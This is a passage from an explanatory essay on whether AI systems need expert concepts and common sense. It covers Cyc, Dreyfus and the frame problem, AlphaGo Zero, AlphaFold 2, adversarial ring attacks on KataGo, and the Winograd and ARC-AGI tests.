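Adding the missing knowledge was slow because experts can't simply recite the rules they use. A programmer has to interview them, write some rules, test the rules on cases and go back to the experts with the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create the first expert systems, called this the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed solving both this bottleneck and brittleness with a large base of knowledge about the everyday world.

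In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competent work on many useful tasks. But they argued that outside its field, an expert system has no general knowledge or analogies to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then compare the circuit to water pipes and look for leaks, and finally try hitting it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

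Combining many expert systems would not help, because each leaves out whatever its own task doesn't need. Suppose someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realize that the machine can still take large parts, but not small ones that might fall through. A scheduling program that treats the machine as a single item on a list can't work this out.

Two of Lenat's own earlier programs had also stalled. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and made many surprising discoveries before it stopped producing interesting ideas. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields before it did too. Lenat concluded that both had started with too little knowledge, because a learner can make sense of new things only by relating them to what it already knows.

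The plan for the new system, Cyc, was to enter knowledge by hand until the program could learn faster by reading. People enter knowledge at a fairly constant rate. A program learns slowly from reading at first, because it lacks the knowledge that writers take for granted, but it speeds up as it learns more. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to need about a decade of hand entry and another of reading, after which the system would have to make discoveries of its own to learn anything new.

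Lenat and Feigenbaum also had an answer to Bar-Hillel's objection that people know infinitely many facts. The system would store fewer than a million *frames*, each a structured description of one concept, and infer the rest. A million frames allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of them. One estimate of the number needed was 900,000, based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each. Another, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, was about 800,000, on the assumption that people form four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours until adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the project would take about ten years, 200 person-years of work and $50 million. They admitted that they had only a "moderate basis" for the overall plan.

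### What Cyc became

Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and entered the facts that the writers had assumed readers knew. One such fact was that if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had by then entered about a million statements by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. One statement was that people have to be awake to eat. Another was that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Most of the statements have exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, but they can see a heart during heart surgery, and they can see neither in total darkness. The team therefore sorted the statements into hundreds of situations, such as a wedding or a camping trip,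 each with its own assumptions.

Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support learning and language understanding, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered Cyc's commercial launch. One early project was for the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors would find patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart). This involved adding new information to Cyc and building a new interface, much as the makers of an ordinary expert system would have done.

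Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. That is ten times the labor in the 1987 forecast and four times the money and the time, yet Cyc never reached the stage of teaching itself by reading. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence. The company behind Cyc was secretive and never entered it in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much its common sense contributed to any product. One failed project doesn't prove that the method is hopeless, but its supporters no longer have an estimate of how many rules would be enough.

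### Dreyfus's objection and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that no such list would work, however long. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* gives the example of betting on a horse. Usually only the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition matter. But on a particular day, the deciding factor may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner.

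A program might contain the fact about the allergy and still fail to identify it as relevant when there is goldenrod beside the track. If the programmer adds a rule for deciding what is relevant, that rule will have exceptions, so the program needs another rule to determine when the first applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a list of neutral facts. Their bodies, needs and years of practice dealing with things and other people make certain features of a situation stand out as important. He considered this background a skill, like riding a bicycle, that nobody can turn into a set of facts without losing what makes it work.

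Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond to whole situations, so a rule-based program could become competent but never expert. MYCIN's scores count against this, at least for prescribing from a written summary. The skill the brothers had in mind may have gone into examining the patient and writing the summary.

A related problem, the *frame problem*, arose within logic itself. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions formally so that a program could plan. Stating what an action changes is fairly easy, but the programmer also has to state what it leaves the same. If a nurse gives a patient penicillin, it doesn't follow logically that the patient still has the same name or is still in the same bed. With *m* actions and *n* properties, this can take up to *m* × *n* statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties could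 require 100,000, nearly all about things that stay the same.

Logicians have largely solved this technical version. One tool is McCarthy's circumscription, which assumes that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. A database can then list birds and airplanes as things that fly, add penguins as an exception, and leave out camels. Similarly, a program can assume that an action changes nothing unless some fact requires a change. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986 that a simple version of this assumption fails. If someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots, the program can just as well conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait, since that involves no more changes than the victim's death. Later systems of logic fixed this problem.

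Philosophers often use "the frame problem" to mean the wider problem of how anyone with millions of beliefs finds the few that matter now without checking all the others. Dreyfus was concerned with this wider problem, and assuming that most things stay the same does not help solve it.

### The reply from Cyc's side

Lenat and Feigenbaum did not mention Dreyfus, but they discussed limits that might hold "in principle". They accepted that perception, emotion and movement were awkward for their approach. They proposed describing these in enough detail for a program to understand people who see, feel and move. For example, a program doesn't need to have hay fever to infer that hay fever slows down a horse.

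Lenat and Feigenbaum treated the ability to find relevant facts as more knowledge that someone could enter into the program. The program would first find useful connections by searching very widely. The team would then study how people avoid most of that search, and add what it learned to the program. Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded all this as engineering, and thought the way to find out whether it worked was to build the system.

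The reply about bodies is reasonable, but the one about relevance mostly postpones the difficulty. If Cyc has one set of assumptions for weddings and another for supermarkets, it must first choose which set to use. When a woman in a white dress is buying forty bottles of champagne in a supermarket, the program has to work out which of these facts matters before it can choose a set, but it needs the assumptions in that set to work this out.

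### What language models change

Language models have much of the knowledge that Lenat's team tried to write down, and nobody had to enter it as rules. In 1995 Lenat used a version of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen to argue that statistics could not settle such ambiguities. He also thought such facts were too obvious for anyone to publish. But what people write is usually consistent with these facts even when it doesn't state them. Characters in stories take home half a sandwich but not half a table, so a language model can learn the difference from text, as it does with the two meanings of "pen".

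Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that a system needs broad knowledge, but wrong about how it could acquire that knowledge. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, a 2023 essay on Lenat's work, agrees "wholeheartedly" with the first point and treats how to encode the knowledge as a separate question. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes. Neural networks have since acquired more knowledge than Cyc ever had, without starting from a hand-built base. The idea that a learner with little knowledge learns slowly is still partly right, since language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

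Lenat and Feigenbaum had also advised builders of knowledge-based systems to avoid tasks that need broad common sense until Cyc or something like it succeeded. This was a form of the difficulty claim, and they assumed that entering knowledge by hand was the only way to begin. Cyc's history supports the premise that nobody can list all the relevant context in advance, but, as with translation, the forecast did not follow from that premise.

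Dreyfus was right that common sense would not come from a list of facts plus rules for choosing among them, because a language model contains neither. But in the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, he also argued that a neural network would have to share people's needs and have a body like theirs to generalize as they do. Language models have no bodies, yet the best match professional translators in many languages. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models learned from writers who have bodies, and picked up those writers' sense of what matters along with their words. That is plausible, but it means that a machine can acquire the background from text, without having a body.

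Relevance remains a weak point. The models that Zouhar and colleagues tested on hard sentences did far better when they were given a description of what a good translation had to get right than when they had to infer it. If lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, as Lenat and Feigenbaum believed, models that had the knowledge should have done much better without help. The result fits Dreyfus's view better, although his argument applied equally to ordinary sentences, and the models translate most of those correctly.

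## Go and protein folding: expert results from narrow systems

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the necessity claim about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. A program that good would have general intelligence, he thought, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

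Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 refuted Hofstadter's prediction that only a generally intelligent program could beat anyone at chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis noted that the program knew little about chess and couldn't explain what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won an earlier match by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, which Deep Blue couldn't do.

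People then expected computers to take much longer to master Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told a reporter that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. The reporter recalled this forecast in Deccan Herald after it had failed. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

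### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts, so it might have picked up their concepts along with their moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed that possibility with AlphaGo Zero, a new program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

The program has a single neural network, which takes the current position and the recent moves as input. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, which is a guess at which moves are worth considering, and an estimate of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

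A search then improves on these guesses by looking ahead. It runs through possible continuations about 1,600 times per turn, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average estimate of the positions the search has reached through the move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *c* is a constant. Take *c* = 1 and suppose the search has made 100 visits in total. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 79 visits and an average of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.375. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 4 visits and an average of 0, so its score is 0 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.4. The search visits B next, although A has the higher average so far. If B leads to good positions, its average rises and it gets more visits; otherwise the search soon goes back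 to A.

After the opening, the program plays whichever move has the most visits. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities toward each move's share of the search's visits, and its estimates of who will win toward the actual result. The next search therefore starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network then learns.

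After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Search accounted for much of this strength. The larger network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

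AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to learn the ladder, a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board and that beginners learn in their first lessons.

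People supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the input and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. This is far less than the hundreds of rules in MYCIN, and none of it is advice on how to play well.

A defender of the bottleneck argument can answer that Go isn't the kind of context-dependent task the argument is about, because everything relevant is on the board or in the rules. That is a fair objection, so Go refutes Hofstadter's prediction more clearly than it refutes the general argument. Protein structure is a better test because a protein's shape can depend on factors outside its sequence.

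### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had structures for about 100,000 proteins but sequences for billions. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years, and simulating the physics took too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins.

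Evolution also provides evidence about a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, although their sequences differ. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart on the chain. Suppose most species have a bulky amino acid at position 12 and a small one at position 80, while a few species have the reverse. The two positions probably touch, since changing only one would leave a gap or cause a collision. Researchers find such patterns by lining up related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment.

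*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's neural network for this problem. Its input is a sequence, the alignment and, where available, the structures of a few related proteins. The network builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, and passes information between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers. It updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with each third position. For example, if A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The last part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates them into a structure. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process several times.

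Jumper and colleagues first trained the network on experimental structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

In CASP, the field's main test, teams compete every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. This measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. On 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives among the training structures, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

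The network can also make correct predictions when some context is missing. One of the CASP proteins binds a zinc ion. The ion was not in the input, and AlphaFold 2 can't represent it, but the program still put the surrounding atoms in the right places. It can also predict some proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of hemoglobin. Training had rewarded it for predicting the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and sequences that bind zinc or haem presumably have recognizable patterns. This shortcut is very useful because the network can give the right answer without a model of everything else in the cell.

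AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when contact with other proteins determined most of a protein's shape. It also predicts only the final shape. The network produces intermediate structures as it calculates, but nothing in its training makes them match the stages through which a real chain folds. The program does not choose which protein to study or work out what a structure means for a disease.

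Its successors cover more kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins bound to small molecules. These systems are still narrow, and people decide what to use them for.

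### Conditions for narrow success

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 learned in different ways, but their tasks had a similar form.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Board position and recent moves | Sequence, related sequences and known structures |
| Output | A legal move | Positions of atoms |
| Source of feedback | The rules, which determine who won | Structures found by experiment |
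| Goal chosen by people | Win the game | Match the experimental structure |

Both systems had inputs and outputs in a fixed form, so neither had to interpret a request. The rules of Go also determine who won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result without human help. Testing one predicted protein structure may take a laboratory months, but decades of experiments had already produced enough data to learn from instead. In both cases, people had already defined the goal as something a computer could measure.

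The assistant who had to move Anna's meeting has none of these advantages. Requests arrive in any form, there is no archive of millions of meetings rescheduled well, and the client's annoyance is hard to measure. Yet most people would find that job far easier than professional Go. The amount of intelligence a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a narrow system can do it.

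Meeting the conditions also took considerable expertise. Experimenters solved the structures, the CASP organizers devised a blind test, and AlphaFold's designers built geometry into the network. The necessity claim is false for the task they ended up with, but it could still be true of the wider job of finding such a task in a new field.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

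The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, which stopped this strategy completely, and trained another adversary.

This adversary found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the version with the passing rule and no search. It won 97 percent of games against ordinary KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent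 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs with the same method.

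### The missing concept

For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent. It often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. A human player would see the danger much earlier and save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which is easy.

KataGo has the rule of capture built in and applies it correctly whenever its search reaches the capture. The fault is in how the network evaluates positions many moves earlier. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. For example, a network that adds up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone might count some of them twice when the stones form a ring. A person who understands that a group without liberties dies, whatever its shape, can apply that concept to rings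 too.

Wang and colleagues found traces of the problem inside the network by comparing a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke it. The network's activity was similar in the earlier layers but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on rings altered the same channels. These results roughly locate the fault but don't show what method the network uses.

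Attempts to repair KataGo provide better evidence. From December 2022, its developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions containing rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 percent of games against a repaired version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One of these alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

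| Program under attack | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

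In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggested that some of the new attacks work because the damage comes too many moves later for the network to predict. This explanation fits the new attacker in the table, which won only 4 percent of games once its opponent examined 4,096 positions. It fits the other ring attacks less well, since several of them still worked against much deeper searches.

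The successful ring attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to resist one often lost to the next. This suggests that the extra training taught KataGo to recognize particular kinds of ring but not the general concept. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself may rarely see a ring attack, because neither side has learned that it works.

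A different network design may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was much better at recognizing ladders, which also depend on stones far apart. Tseng and colleagues note that this design resisted known ring positions better but was still vulnerable. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines another approach, in which programs search only the part of the board that affects a group to prove whether it can survive. Such a proof doesn't depend on the network's judgment being right, but so far the method works on set problems, not whole games.

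### Whether the gap matters

A missing concept that almost never comes up has very little effect on ordinary play. People used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher for about three years before anyone published the ring attack. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. Shin had said beforehand that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a player might need six stones. Shin won the deciding game by calmly securing territory without any trick. The gap between KataGo and top humans in ordinary play may therefore be smaller than many believed, but three games are too few to measure it, and Shin was not confident of winning consistently even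 with two stones.

The gap matters much more when someone is looking for it. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness, which a program meets if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and reliably do much better. Every version they tested failed, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring. An average win rate doesn't reveal this kind of failure. If a bank used an equally uneven program to detect fraud, people would soon search for a similar weakness.

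AlphaFold is in a safer position than KataGo because no opponent chooses its proteins and it estimates its own accuracy for each part of a structure. These estimates correlate well with the true accuracy (about 0.76), so a biologist has some warning of which parts may be wrong. KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning in the games it lost because of ring-shaped groups of stones.

Hofstadter's standard was winning, and by that standard narrow programs passed the best human players years ago. One could still save the necessity claim by adopting a stricter standard, under which a real expert would never lose a ring this way. The ring attack supports a more limited point, close to the one Davis made about Kasparov. A professional who lost to this trick would ask what had gone wrong and be ready for it in the next game. KataGo lost to it hundreds of times in a row because its network didn't change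 between games, and its developer had to notice the pattern and change the training.

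## Tests designed to be passed only by understanding

KataGo plays Go better than almost anyone, yet it has no reliable concept of when a group of stones is safe. Winning at an expert's game is therefore weak evidence that a program has the expert's concepts. Some researchers have looked for stronger evidence by designing tests that are easy for people but should be impossible to pass with shortcuts. The best known are the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is about pronouns, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles and games. AI systems did badly on both for years and then improved very quickly.

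### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Readers get both right without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that an object won't fit if it is too big or if the container is too small. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, the text doesn't state this knowledge.

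A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, but in which the same pronoun refers to different nouns. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence in every pair and wrong about the other, so on average it will score 50 percent, the same as guessing. Any other method that ignores the word that changes will also average 50 percent.

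The designers also had to exclude shortcuts that use the changed word. They rejected a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. Their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, also required the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a body of text would reliably give the answers. A sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast breaks this rule, because a program could search the web for "fast racecar" and "fast school bus" and choose the more common phrase. Searching for large trophies and large suitcases should not help with Levesque's example.

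The rule was hard to apply because Google's results vary between users and change over time. It also covered only simple phrase counts. Language models also rely on statistics about text, but much more complicated ones.

The designers believed that a program with the knowledge needed to pass would also know a great deal more, which is a limited form of the sufficiency claim. Hofstadter, whose prediction about chess had failed, correctly predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would lead to "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one kind of sentence, without any understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance.

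### From 58 to 90 percent

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in 2016. Its first round used 60 pronoun questions from published texts, which were easier to collect than schemas. Six programs took part, and the best answered 58 percent correctly. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had entered to solve the published practice examples, and did no better than guessing. Nobody won a prize, and the contest never reached its second round.

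Language models changed this within three years. Developers took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on sentences like those in the test. Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 percent in November, compared with about 95 percent for people.

A program could answer some of the sentences by word association, without understanding them. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences in the set of 273. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score (37 + 118)/273, or about 57 percent, so these sentences alone can't explain a score of 90 percent.

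In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that there were also subtler patterns, because people who write many questions tend to repeat themselves without noticing. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear. Then they used an automatic filter to look for patterns that people might miss.

The filter first used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each question into a list of numbers. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, to predict from these numbers whether the first or second option was right. Each classifier then predicted the answers to questions outside its sample. The team removed questions for which at least 75 percent of the predictions were right, up to 500 at a time, and repeated the process until too few questions qualified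 for removal.

In one of the removed questions, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve it by matching the positive words "exciting" and "loved". In a question that was kept, Robert woke up at nine while Samuel woke up at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school".

People answered 94 percent of the remaining questions correctly. The best model scored 59.4 percent after training on 800 questions and 79.1 percent after training on about 41,000. The same project achieved the record of 90.1 percent on the original sentences with a model trained on WinoGrande questions.

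The drop suggests that the models had less common sense than their earlier scores implied, but the filter exaggerates the drop. It removes a question whenever simple classifiers can find the answer in the numbers RoBERTa uses to represent it, whether those numbers reflect an accidental pattern or a correct understanding of the situation. RoBERTa was also one of the models tested, so its score was bound to fall somewhat. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

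Kocijan and colleagues concluded that AI had largely overcome the challenge but had not solved the problem of common sense. Models that chose the right noun were often unable to give the right explanation, or even pick it from a list. Kocijan and colleagues also cite Elazar and colleagues, who found that scores dropped significantly once they corrected for lenient scoring, flawed questions and knowledge leaked from training data. Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped design the test, so they were conceding that it had not measured what they wanted. The paper's conclusion about common sense is convincing for the systems of 2019, which could do little beyond tasks of this kind, but it doesn't settle whether later models have common sense.

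### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that no test of a fixed skill can measure intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people start out knowing nothing about Go and reach the same level, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, the first acquired the skill more efficiently. A fair comparison must account for what each learner knew at the start, how much experience each had, how wide a range of tasks each can learn, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

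The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, applies this idea to small grids of colored squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one kind of puzzle, the rule is to erase everything except the largest shape. The largest shape might be red in one example and blue in another, so the solver can infer that color doesn't matter. Given a new grid with a big green L and three small squares, the solver should draw only the L. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

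In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did poorly even as they grew much larger. Scores rose sharply from late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering.

### Harder puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but combines several rules or requires several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

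The designers describe every puzzle as solvable by people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that a puzzle qualified if two people solved it in at most two attempts. Nine or ten people usually tried each puzzle, so it could qualify even if most of them failed. In an independent study of version 1, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. Astra is therefore probably better at these puzzles than a typical person.

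ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win, so the player has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

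The score depends on how many moves a system makes. If a good first-time human player needs *h* moves to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores roughly (*h*/*a*)² for that level. With *h* = 10, a system that takes 20 moves gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. This penalizes trying things at random, but it also means that a system could finish every level and still score only about 6 percent if it took four times as many moves as the human.

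When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves, which is close to having a conceptual model, though only of a very small world.

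### What the setup contributes

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness passes it each new screen and sends back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, and condenses it when the conversation gets long. The same model can score very differently in the two setups.

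| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3 percent figure comes from OpenAI's own test, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard setup, according to results released on December 4 and reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Fable therefore leads GPT-6.2 Astra when both have to rely on notes.

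The adapted setup supplies memory but no information about the games. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play badly, but we would not conclude that they were unable to work out the rules. The adapted scores are therefore better evidence about reasoning, while the standard ones also measure how well a model writes notes for itself. Chollet accepted general settings that all customers can use, provided nobody developed them for the test and the reports give the settings and cost.

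Software written for particular games can raise a model's score on one game without helping it on another. With a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game, for which the researchers had supplied the strategy, and 0 percent on another. Without the harness, it scored 0 percent on both.

### Practice on similar puzzles

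Developers can also prepare a model for the test during training. The model can generate new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the solutions automatically and learn from the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the real test will be entirely new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the usual ARC colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the name of the test.

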